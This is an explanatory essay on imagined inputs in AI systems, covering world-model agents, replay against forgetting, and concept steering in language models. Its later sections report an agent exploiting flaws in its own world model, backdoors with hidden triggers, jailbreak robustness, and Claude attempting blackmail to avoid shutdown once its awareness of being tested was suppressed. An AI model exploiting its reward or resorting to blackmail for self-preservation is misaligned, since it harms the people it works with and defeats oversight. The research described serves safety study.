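Researchers can let a game-playing program practice only in imagination, then move it to the real game and count its points. This tests whether an imagined input can stand in for a real one during learning, although researchers can't ask the program what it experienced while it imagined the game. Because they built the program, they also know which parts of it receive which signals, something nobody yet knows about a brain.

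### One imagined step

These programs use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. ("Agent" here means the whole program, not one of Minsky's small processes.) Some agents contain a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to. It usually has two parts. An *encoder* compresses an observation, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers called a *latent state*. A *transition model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Minsky's imagining machine, Seer, was an early sketch of a similar idea.

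In the real game, the encoder E turns the frame *x* at time *t* into a latent state *z*. A controller C then chooses an action *a*, using *z* and a memory *h* of what has happened so far:

zₜ = E(xₜ)

aₜ = C(zₜ, hₜ)

The game responds with a new frame, and the cycle starts again. In an imagined game there is no new frame. The transition model M assigns probabilities to the possible next latent states, and the program draws one of them at random:

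zₜ₊₁ ~ M(zₜ, aₜ, hₜ)

The controller uses this predicted state exactly as it would use one from the encoder. The picture can affect the action only through *z* and *h*, as in the one-route rabbit. If M produced the same states and rewards as the real game, the controller would learn the same things from them. It remains uncertain whether the predictions are accurate and whether the latent state contains everything the task requires.

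### Learning to dodge fireballs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a controller with a predictive model in 1990. *World Models*, which he wrote with David Ha in 2018, was the first work to make the idea succeed at scale with images, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *World Models* used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of more than 750 counts as solving the task.

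The experiment had five steps:

1. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions.
2. They trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly redraw it.
3. They trained a transition model to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. They trained a controller inside the imagined game, with an evolutionary method that tries many versions of the controller and builds on the best ones.
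5. They put the finished controller into the real game.

The agent survived for about 900 steps in the imagined game and about 1,100 in the real one, where its controller had never practiced. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers and the world model had about six million, so most of what the agent had learned about the game was in the world model.

Some visual detail was clearly unnecessary, since the agent played well even though the decoder didn't always get the number of monsters right when it redrew the frames. But the latent states the controller practiced on were still something like compressed pictures, because the encoder had learned to preserve what each frame looked like. They were far from the bare summary Minsky had in mind. An agent given only the summary "a fireball is coming" couldn't work out which way to move.

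In a second game, a car race, the results showed that an accurate latent state of the present moment can also be insufficient. Here the controller learned in the real game. When it received only *z*, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and the average score was 632. When it also received the memory *h*, the average was 906. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is turning, and *h* carries information about what is likely to happen next.

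### A game without fireballs

In early versions of the Doom experiment, the agent learned to move so that the imagined monsters never fired, and if a fireball began to form, it moved to make the fireball disappear. These tricks didn't work in the real game. The transition model only approximated the game, and training rewarded any behavior that scored well in the model, including behavior that led to states where its predictions were wrong. The controller could also use the model's internal memory *h*, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

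To fix this, they made the imagined game less predictable by adjusting a *temperature*, τ, which controls how randomly the program draws the next state. A common method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 lowers that chance to less than one in a billion, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 13 percent.

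Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters didn't fire, no matter what the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score without learning anything useful, then scored slightly below random play (210) in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent had to learn to dodge.

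The two agents with the highest imagined scores did worst in the real game, so choosing the right temperature required tests there. Even when a predicted state affects learning exactly as a real one would, what is learned can be wrong. The same can happen to people, as when someone comes to like a colleague because of a pleasant day they only imagined.

Random play was enough to collect examples of everything that mattered in these two games. In a harder game, a random player would never reach the later levels, so a model trained on its games couldn't predict them. For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose that the agent alternate between practicing in imagination and playing the real game, using the new recordings to correct the model. They also suggest rewarding the agent for visiting places where the model predicts badly, so that the model's errors get corrected rather than exploited.

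### Keeping only what affects the score

Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder had to preserve information about everything in the frame, including bricks that no fireball would ever touch. An agent whose world model has limited capacity might do better to use it for something other than such details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that traditional methods train a model without considering how it will be used.

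The alternative is to ask only that the model lead to the same evaluations as the real environment. To state this precisely, we need an operation that reinforcement learning uses to evaluate a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here the policy π chooses an action A in state *s*, *r* is the reward, and S′ is the state that follows. The function *v* assigns a value to each state, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that could happen. So T_π v(s) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up. Let T̃_π be the same calculation with the rewards and transitions that a learned model predicts. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model *value equivalent* to the environment if

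T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

where Π and V are whichever sets of policies and value functions the agent will use. The question of which responses a simulus has to reproduce is therefore part of the definition. A model can be value equivalent for one pair of sets and useless for another.

Suppose a robot is in a room with red or blue walls, each equally likely. If it leaves, it earns one point and the task ends. If it waits, it earns nothing and the walls change to a random color. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, leaving is worth 1 and waiting once before leaving is worth 0.9, whatever the wall color. A model could therefore represent both colors by a single latent state, "in the room", and still predict every reward and value correctly. This works as long as every policy in Π acts the same way for both colors and every function in V gives them the same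 value. A model trained to reconstruct the robot's camera image would have to keep the color.

Now suppose that leaving a blue room loses the robot a point instead of earning one. A robot that could see the color would leave red rooms at once and wait in blue ones until the walls turned red, a strategy worth about 0.91 points on average. A robot with only the shared latent state can't do this. For it, leaving is worth 0 points on average, however long it waits first. More practice in imagination wouldn't help, because the imagined rooms have no color either. The encoder would have to learn to encode the difference between red and blue.

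Grimm and colleagues prove this more generally. As the set of policies Π and the set of value functions V grow, fewer models qualify, and when the sets include every policy and every value function, only a perfect model of the environment does. So a model can leave out details only if it will never be used in ways that require them. The same probably applies to Minsky's fantasy about Challenger. A sense of threat may be enough to keep someone awake, but it won't help them recognize Challenger at a conference.

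### Planning without a picture of the board

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, is the best-known example of the approach. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that the program learns together. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is another name for a latent state here:

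s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The second predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an imagined action:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The third uses a hidden state to predict which moves are promising (*p*) and how well the game is likely to go (*v*):

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To choose a move in a board game, MuZero starts from the current board and applies *g* 800 times to explore different sequences of moves. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, values and promising moves match what later happened in the game and what MuZero's own searches recommended. Training does not require a hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

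MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, even though it planned with a model it had learned, while AlphaZero was given the rules of each game. MuZero also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, where programs that planned with learned models had previously done poorly. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with the true rules, even when both programs had about a hundred times longer to plan than during training.

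In Atari games, more planning during play helped MuZero only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulated steps. MuZero played well even when it just used its initial estimate of the best move. Imagined futures still seem to have helped it learn. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network without search, it learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score.

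MuZero is only a partial example of high-level representations standing in for a stimulus. Each imagined sequence starts from a board that the program has observed. Its training doesn't require the hidden states to keep visual detail, but it doesn't remove that detail either, so they may contain far more about the board than they need to. The results show that an agent can plan very well without being trained to reconstruct what it sees, but they don't show how little a hidden state could contain and still support that planning.

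### What reconstruction is good for

A model that has to reconstruct pictures can use too much of its capacity on details that matter little to the agent. In Doom, a wall fills much more of the frame than a distant fireball, so a model can get most of the pixels right and still miss the fireball that will kill the player. Grimm and colleagues show that a similar problem can occur even in a simple mathematical setting. When a model is too limited to describe the environment perfectly, the version that best fits the observed changes may not be value equivalent, even when another version the agent could have learned is.

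Pictures, however, give the agent a lot to learn from, because every frame provides thousands of pixels to predict, while a reward may arrive only once in several minutes. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use this by learning their latent states partly from reconstructing images. But the controller practices only on sequences of predicted latent states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a Dreamer agent trains its encoder and its memory together, unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's model.

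DreamerV3, which Hafner's team described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Collecting them takes a long series of steps with few rewards along the way. In the team's tests, performance depended mostly on the training signal from reconstructing observations, and less on the signals from predicting rewards and values. Later that year, the team reported that Dreamer 4 could obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play and practice in imagination.

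These results are compatible with value equivalence, because a detail can be unnecessary for choosing an action but still useful for learning what to represent. Once Dreamer has learned its latent states, it can imagine without generating images, but it might not have learned such good states without being trained to reconstruct images.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, learns by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of a video. It never reconstructs pixels, so it can ignore details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. After training on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could predict how a robot arm's movements would change the latent state. It could then make an arm pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in the training recordings, by choosing movements whose predicted result was close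 to the latent state of a goal picture. Because its latent states don't depend on the rewards of any particular task, it should handle a change of task better than a model built around one score. It could still fail if the new task depended on something it had learned to ignore.

### Remembering without redrawing

Imagined inputs can also protect what a network has already learned. A network trained to recognize cats and dogs usually loses that ability if it is then trained only on cows and horses. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. One remedy is *generative replay*, in which a second network produces imitation pictures of cats and dogs to mix in with the pictures of cows and horses.

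Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, two new ones at a time. They found that crude, blurry imitations of earlier digits still prevented much of the forgetting. Even one imitation for every 128 new examples helped. The researchers suggest that it is much easier to avoid forgetting something than to learn it for the first time.

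The method failed on small color photographs of 100 kinds of things. The researchers then stopped the replay partway down, an idea they took from the brain, which doesn't send its mental images all the way back to the retina. They first trained the network's lowest layers on a different set of photographs, then froze them. To replay a category such as "bicycle", the network drew a random point from the region of its top layer assigned to bicycles. Feedback connections turned this point into a pattern of activity in a middle layer. The pattern then went back up through the higher layers as if a real photograph had caused it, and the network trained on the result.

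This replay is one of the most literal machine versions of a simulus. The early layers, which handle edges and textures, take no part in it, so they can't fill in low-level detail afterwards.

van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, give accuracies for networks that learned the 100 categories ten at a time.

| Training method | Accuracy on all 100 categories |
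|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 8.0% |
| Replay of pictures | 9.2% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 21.5% |
| Brain-inspired replay, with limits on changing important connections | 34.4% |
| All categories learned together | 54.1% |

*Class-Incremental Learning Using Generative Experience Replay Based on Time-aware Regularization* (2023) separately reports similar figures, 6.2 percent for replayed pictures and 21.0 percent for brain-inspired replay. But brain-inspired replay includes several other changes, such as control over which category the network replays, so the gap isn't due to the level of replay alone. When the 2020 team added or removed the changes one at a time, replaying at a middle layer had the largest effect, but no single change was enough to match the full method.

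Replaying middle-layer patterns may have worked better than replaying pictures only because the generated pictures were poor. When both were passed through the same kind of network, the patterns came closer than the pictures to matching the effects of real photographs. A very good picture generator might close the gap, but it would take much more computation to train and run.

Even the middle-layer patterns were a poor substitute for real photographs. In the 2021 paper, the researchers trained a classifier only on generated patterns from all 100 categories at once, so it had no earlier categories to forget. It scored 33.8 percent, while a network trained on all the real photographs together scored 54.1 percent. The system had successfully skipped the sensory detail, but the higher-level patterns it generated were still not accurate or varied enough.

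### When the code changes

Replayed internal states can go out of date as a network learns, whereas replayed pictures don't. A pattern of activity in a middle layer has meaning only for the layers that use it. If the layers below continue to learn, a real bicycle will start to cause a different pattern from the one being replayed. A K-line would have the same problem if the agents it was attached to had since taken on other functions.

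Researchers therefore tend to freeze the lower layers or slow down their learning. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) describes the second approach, which an earlier team designed so that smartphones could keep learning without storing old images. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) calculates that, for one common network, a stored internal description takes up a twelfth of the space of the small photograph it came from.

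Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, froze their encoder completely. For each category, they stored the centers of several clusters of latent states and how widely the states varied around each center. They then drew new states from these clusters whenever the network learned other categories. They call this a world model, but it doesn't predict what happens over time. On the same 100 categories, learned ten at a time, replay raised final accuracy from 9 to 37 percent. Accuracy on photographs from the first 90 categories rose from zero to about a third, but accuracy on the newest ten fell somewhat. In preliminary experiments where the encoder was free to change, replay stopped working.

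A frozen encoder can't learn to detect new features. The 2020 team expected their network to struggle with images very unlike those used to train its early layers. An agent that can't tell red from blue, like the robot, couldn't learn to do so if its encoder were frozen.

Thandiackal, Portenier and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning*, avoided this by training a generator to produce images that caused the same internal activity as real photographs, whether or not the images looked right in other ways. Because the replay started from an image, every layer of the network could keep learning, including the lower layers, which needed images to learn from when the higher layers did not. The method beat the best earlier results on two sets of photographs.

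## What does a language or vision model do when a concept is activated inside it?

Researchers can activate a concept inside a language model while it processes text about something else, then compare the result with what the model does when the text mentions the concept. This comparison is much harder to make in an animal or a person.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and dozens of layers adjust these numbers in turn. The numbers mostly identify the token in the first layers and mostly determine the prediction of the next token in the last layers. The layers in between encode more abstract information, such as which country a passage is about, so they are the natural place to look for high-level representations.

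### Making a concept vector

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a simple method on Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activity just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average activity for the same prompt with other words. What remains is a *concept vector*:

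v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The same subtraction works for things that are harder to name. Subtracting activity on control text from activity on text in capital letters gives a vector that Claude associated with loudness and shouting.

To inject the concept, researchers add the vector to the model's activity *h* while it processes unrelated text:

h′ = h + c v

This is also called *steering*. The strength *c* sets how far the state moves. If a layer's activity were just two numbers, (2, 1), and the vector were (0, 3), a strength of 1 would give (2, 4) and a strength of 2 would give (2, 7). The earlier the layer where the vector is added, the more processing steps it passes through. A vector added near the end can do little except change the next word.

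Lindsey mostly got the best results about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4 for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Both studies used these settings because they made models more likely to report the injected concept, so another response might need a different layer. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the best layer was only slightly past the middle.

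A vector made this way may contain more than the concept. Lindsey recorded the vector when the model was about to write about bread, so it probably also encodes some tendency to output the word "bread".

### Mentioning it, acting on it, or breaking down

Injecting a concept can make a model talk about it, act as if it had been in the input, or stop making sense.

Talk about the concept is the easiest of these effects to produce. When Lindsey injected "ocean" and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought, Claude said no, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Whether a model can notice an injected concept is a separate question. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which Claude would normally answer no. As the injections got stronger, Claude mentioned the concepts more often but did not answer yes more often.

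If a model mentions a concept after researchers add the concept's vector, that is weak evidence that the vector stood in for a stimulus, because the vector may simply have made a word more likely. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out, it's unsurprising that a model can write "bread" after researchers add a bread direction in a late layer.

A model acts as if a concept had been in its input when it does something else that the real input would have caused. One of Lindsey's experiments comes fairly close to showing this. He asked Claude for the first word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If he had injected the bread vector while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting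 an unrelated concept had a weaker effect, and injecting the bread vector after the answer had no similar effect.

The response therefore depended on both the content and the timing of the injection. At moderate strengths, Claude could still copy the original sentence exactly, so the vector had not overwritten the text. The vector may have stood in for an earlier plan to say "bread" rather than for the word "bread" in the input.

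At high strengths, models begin to break down. With "vegetables" injected, Claude wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which did not answer the question. With "dust", it claimed there was a faint speck of dust. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text. Lindsey counts the dust claim among the signs of what he calls "brain damage". It may not be an as-if response, even though it sounds like one, because a model that is no longer answering the question might write almost anything about dust.

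In the best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic kept a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge strongly active in a version of Claude and briefly let the public talk to it in May 2024. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and sometimes described itself as the bridge.

Long conversations like these are hard to interpret because everything a model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "bridge", it is responding to the word as well as to the vector. This is a little like feedback activating low-level areas in a brain. The cleanest tests therefore use only the first word a model produces.

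### Examples that are not in the prompt

If a prompt contains the pairs "hot: cold" and "big: small", followed by "fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow", because the examples show that the task is to give opposites. In 2023, two teams found that a vector could replace the examples.

Roee Hendel and colleagues copied a model's middle-layer state from a prompt with examples into a run that contained only a new word. Eric Todd and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that carried information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages to make a *function vector*. When they added this vector during a run without examples, the model often still did the task.

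This is close to Minsky's definition of a simulus. The examples are the stimulus, and the vector reproduces one of their high-level effects, the rule that the answer should be an opposite, without reproducing the words "hot" or "small". Hendel's team found that on simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the copied state gave about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that real examples did.

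A model that has only the rule for opposites would probably do much worse on a question about the examples, because it has no way to work out that the second one was "big: small".

These experiments show that the heads can carry a task, but a model might not normally rely on them. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether models do by disabling the heads. The models then became much worse at learning from examples, most clearly the larger ones. This makes it more likely that function vectors work through the same mechanism as the examples they replace.

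### Putting China where France was

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed set of tests, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instead of recording activity on text about a concept, they measured how small changes in a middle layer affect what the model goes on to write. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

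J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_middle

The direction for a word *w* is then

v_w = Jᵀ u_w

where *u_w* is the direction that the model uses at its final layer to score that word. Moving the middle layer's state along v_France therefore makes the model more likely, on average, to write "France" now or later.

One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the spider direction became active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated step, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

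Here the model answered as it would have if the prompt had described an ant, rather than just naming the injected concept. To check whether the ant direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "6", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computed the number of legs after the animals were swapped.

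They then tested whether the same change could affect several responses. They used prompts about the capital of France, its language and its continent, and applied an identical swap each time:

h′ = h + (a − b)(v_China − v_France)

Here *a* measures how much of the France direction the state contains, and *b* measures how much of the China direction it contains. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the new state contains 0.5 of France and 3 of China, and everything outside these two directions stays the same. The equation has the same form as h + c v, but the model's state sets the strength, so the new state contains only as much of China as the original contained of France.

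In this example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, even though the prompts still said "France". Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the right answer for the new concept 76 times (about 40 percent). Sonnet 4.5 would presumably answer most of these simple questions correctly if the prompt contained the new word, so swapping the concept was much less reliable than changing the word itself.

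Doubling the strength raised the number of successes to 101. In the example above, doubling would leave −2 of France and 5.5 of China, amounts that ordinary sentences may never produce. As with the two-route rabbit, a less natural state made the right response more likely.

Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in its own direction. In the equation, if *a* is close to *b*, *a − b* is close to zero and the swap changes almost nothing. Countries were usually strongly present, but number words were not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or use the same middle-layer mechanism with directions that don't match the words.

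### Spanish to report, Spanish to write

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and a question about it, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
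| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages. In the last task, the Spanish text contained an inserted French sentence, and the model still detected it after the swap.

The same high-level change was therefore enough to change some responses but not others. Gurnee and colleagues propose that reporting and flexible reasoning depend on the word directions, while more automatic processes can bypass them. This would resemble the second route in the two-route rabbit. However, they changed the model's activity only during the question. The Spanish passage was still in the input and its activity was unaltered, so a model continuing the text can take the language directly from the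 passage.

An experiment with line breaks avoids this problem. When a passage has lines of roughly equal length, a model that continues it has to track how many characters fit on a line. Asked for the length of a line, Sonnet 4.5 answered 46. After the researchers replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every position in the text, it answered 65. With the same change, it gave the first letter of the number as "S" instead of "F". But when the model continued the passage, it broke the lines in the same places as before.

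In that last task, the number directions were almost entirely inactive, so there was very little to swap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model can represent line length elsewhere than that it ignores an active number direction. Either way, an experimenter who tested only the model's answers to questions would have overestimated how completely the swap replaced one line length with another.

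### An object that is not in the picture

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. An *image encoder* converts the picture into vectors, which a language model then uses much as it uses tokens. Researchers can change these vectors without changing the picture.

In 2025, Mateusz Pach and colleagues activated individual features in the image encoder of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and found that this could steer what the language model wrote. For instance, strengthening a feature for pencils made it write about pencils.

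A pencil feature is higher-level than the pixels of a photograph, but it reaches the language model by the same route as information from a real picture. The later stages then work as usual, as they do when a mouse's visual cortex is stimulated. The language model can't check the pixels for a pencil, although the encoder's other vectors still represent the real picture and may contradict the pencil feature.

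Writing about pencils is also different from describing a pencil as part of the scene. A better test would be to ask the model what color the pencil is and where it lies, then compare its answers with those it gives for a picture of a pencil. If the feature encodes only "pencil", the model would have to invent such details. It might do so fluently, and a reader could easily conclude that the feature contained much more than it did.

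Other interventions change which part of the picture a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found a small set of attention heads in the middle layers that control both where a model attends in a picture and what it reports looking at. Changing those heads could alter the report without changing the picture, but it would mostly switch the model between things already in the picture.

### When the right answer comes by the wrong route

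Concept injection is especially likely to create states that no real input would cause, because researchers increase its strength until the response appears. Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural setting, and that it's unclear how his results apply to more natural conditions.

A model may be able to correct some unnatural states. Gurnee and colleagues made ambiguous inputs by mixing the numbers that represent two countries in the model's first layer. In early layers, the model's state reflected the mixture roughly in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Although the experiment did not test this, a slightly wrong vector might be pulled towards an ordinary state in the same way if researchers add it early enough. A vector added after that point might not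 be corrected in the same way.

Even a small change can mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers copy only one direction of a model's activity from one run to another. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network has two units:

- Unit 1 turns on when there is a fox in the picture, but no later part of the network uses it.
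- Unit 2 would make the network answer "run", but it stays at zero for every ordinary picture.

The fox normally affects the answer through some other part of the network. With a fox, the two units are in the state (1, 0), and without one they are in the state (0, 0). Now suppose a researcher tries the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two states has a length of 1/√2 along this diagonal. Copying that amount into the run without a fox gives

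(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

Unit 2 is now at 0.5, and the network may answer "run". The direction combines Unit 1, which detects the fox but doesn't affect the answer, with Unit 2, which can change the answer but never detects anything. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction carries information about the fox to the answer. Copying both units in full would reveal the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), with Unit 2 still at zero.

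Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because even explanations that researchers would consider intuitive and correct can count as illusions under it. They also argued that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice came from how the team had trained and tested its directions. The dispute is partly about what should count as a good explanation. Even if Wu's team is right, a direction that changes the response is not necessarily one that the real stimulus uses, which is the main point for Minsky's claim.

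The word directions that Gurnee and colleagues used could act through a dormant route, one the model doesn't normally use, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the model's output. Several results make this less likely. The spider direction was already active before anyone changed it, and swaps worked best for concepts that were strongly present in an ordinary run. The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was likely to write next. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Removing a dormant route should not cause this loss.

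They also tested concept vectors made from recordings, which are more like Lindsey's. They split each vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the recorded vector made of word directions | 61% |
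| The remainder of the recorded vector | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their normal values | 6% |

The first part typically accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the recorded vector's variance, but it produced most of the effect. Even the remainder worked mainly by changing the word directions later on. This is strong evidence that the swaps work mainly through the word directions. It also suggests that most of a recorded concept vector may be unnecessary for this kind of answer, though other responses could depend on it.

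### Testing a situation that nobody can construct

Activating a representation could also help researchers test how a model would behave in situations they can't create. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers could not write that input, but someone might publish the factors after the model is in use.

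The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that testers could instead search for a *pseudo-input*, a description that limits what the input could be without specifying one, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Evan Hubinger develops the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he quotes two conditions from Christiano: it should still be easy enough for the model to avoid behaving badly on every pseudo-input, and it should be easy to find a pseudo-input on which it does behave badly if one exists. Testers have to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because these assume bad behavior and no model could pass.

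Hubinger approximates the overall probability of bad behavior by looking for the description α that makes the following product as large as possible:

P(bad) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(bad | α)

The approximation multiplies the probability that an input will fit the description when the model is in use by the probability that the model behaves badly on such an input. Suppose one input in 10,000 will contain the factors, and the model behaves badly on 90 percent of these. The product is 0.00009. If a second trigger, which never occurs together with the first, adds another 0.00004, the true probability is 0.00013. The approximation leaves out the second trigger unless testers can also use the description "contains either trigger".

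In a footnote, Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact if and only if some description picks out exactly the inputs that cause bad behavior. A reader correctly objected that this is too strict. The product equals the probability that the description is true *and* the model behaves badly, so it is exact whenever the best description covers all the bad cases, even if it also covers many harmless ones. If the only description is "any input", the first factor is 1 and the second is the overall probability of bad behavior, which is what testers wanted to estimate. A description can therefore make the approximation exact and still be useless. To be helpful, it has to narrow down the possibilities enough for someone to judge what the model would do.

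A pseudo-input is not a simulus, because it doesn't put the tested model into any particular state. In Hubinger's version, a more capable system that includes the model considers the description and estimates both probabilities. *Latent adversarial training* is closer to Minsky's idea, since it changes the model's internal activity directly. As *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) explains, it searches for a change δ that makes the model's output as bad as possible, then trains the model to respond correctly despite the change:

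minimize, over the model's weights, the maximum over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here *f* is the part of the model before the change, *g* is the part after it, *y* is the correct response, and *L* measures how far the output is from *y*. Researchers have to limit the size of the change, δ, because a large enough one could force almost any output. In the RSA-2048 example, they would only need to find the internal switch that the factors would turn on, not the factors themselves.

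In 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this kind of training made language models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also helped to remove *backdoors*, which are behaviors that a model has learned to produce only after a secret trigger. This worked even when the researchers did not use the trigger during training. The backdoor result is more relevant here because testing with the real trigger showed that training against internal changes had improved the model's response to an input it had not seen during that training.

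*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) agrees that the method has made models considerably more robust, but argues that the internal changes used in training cover too narrow a range of harmful behavior. *Latent Personality Alignment* tries to avoid this problem by training on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mention harms. Earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. In all these methods, the search chooses δ for its effect on the output, so it may not match any internal change that a real situation would cause.

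Researchers can also remove a representation to test a situation that is hard to stage. Models often recognize artificial scenarios, so it's hard to find out how they would behave if they thought a scenario was real. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 fictional emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. They then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model explicitly said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

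This revealed a behavior that did not appear in the unaltered test. It doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company, because a state without "fictional" in it may differ from the one real emails would cause.

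## How does a system tell what it generated from what it received?

An imagined stimulus that had all the effects of a real one would be dangerous. A rabbit would run whenever it thought of foxes, and would later remember having met one. For imagination to be useful, some processes must respond to what it produces while others are kept from acting on it. It also helps if the system can later tell that the imagined event didn't happen. Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for distinguishing what came through the senses from what the mind generated.

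### A machine that stops and thinks

Minsky's answer was Seer, the imagining machine in his 2005 draft. Seer uses rules of the form "if the situation is A and you do X, expect B." For example, if a block is lying flat and you stand it up, it will take up less room on the ground. To imagine doing X, Seer replaces its description of what it sees with B. It can then look for a rule that starts from B, and by chaining rules this way it can try out a whole arch before touching a block.

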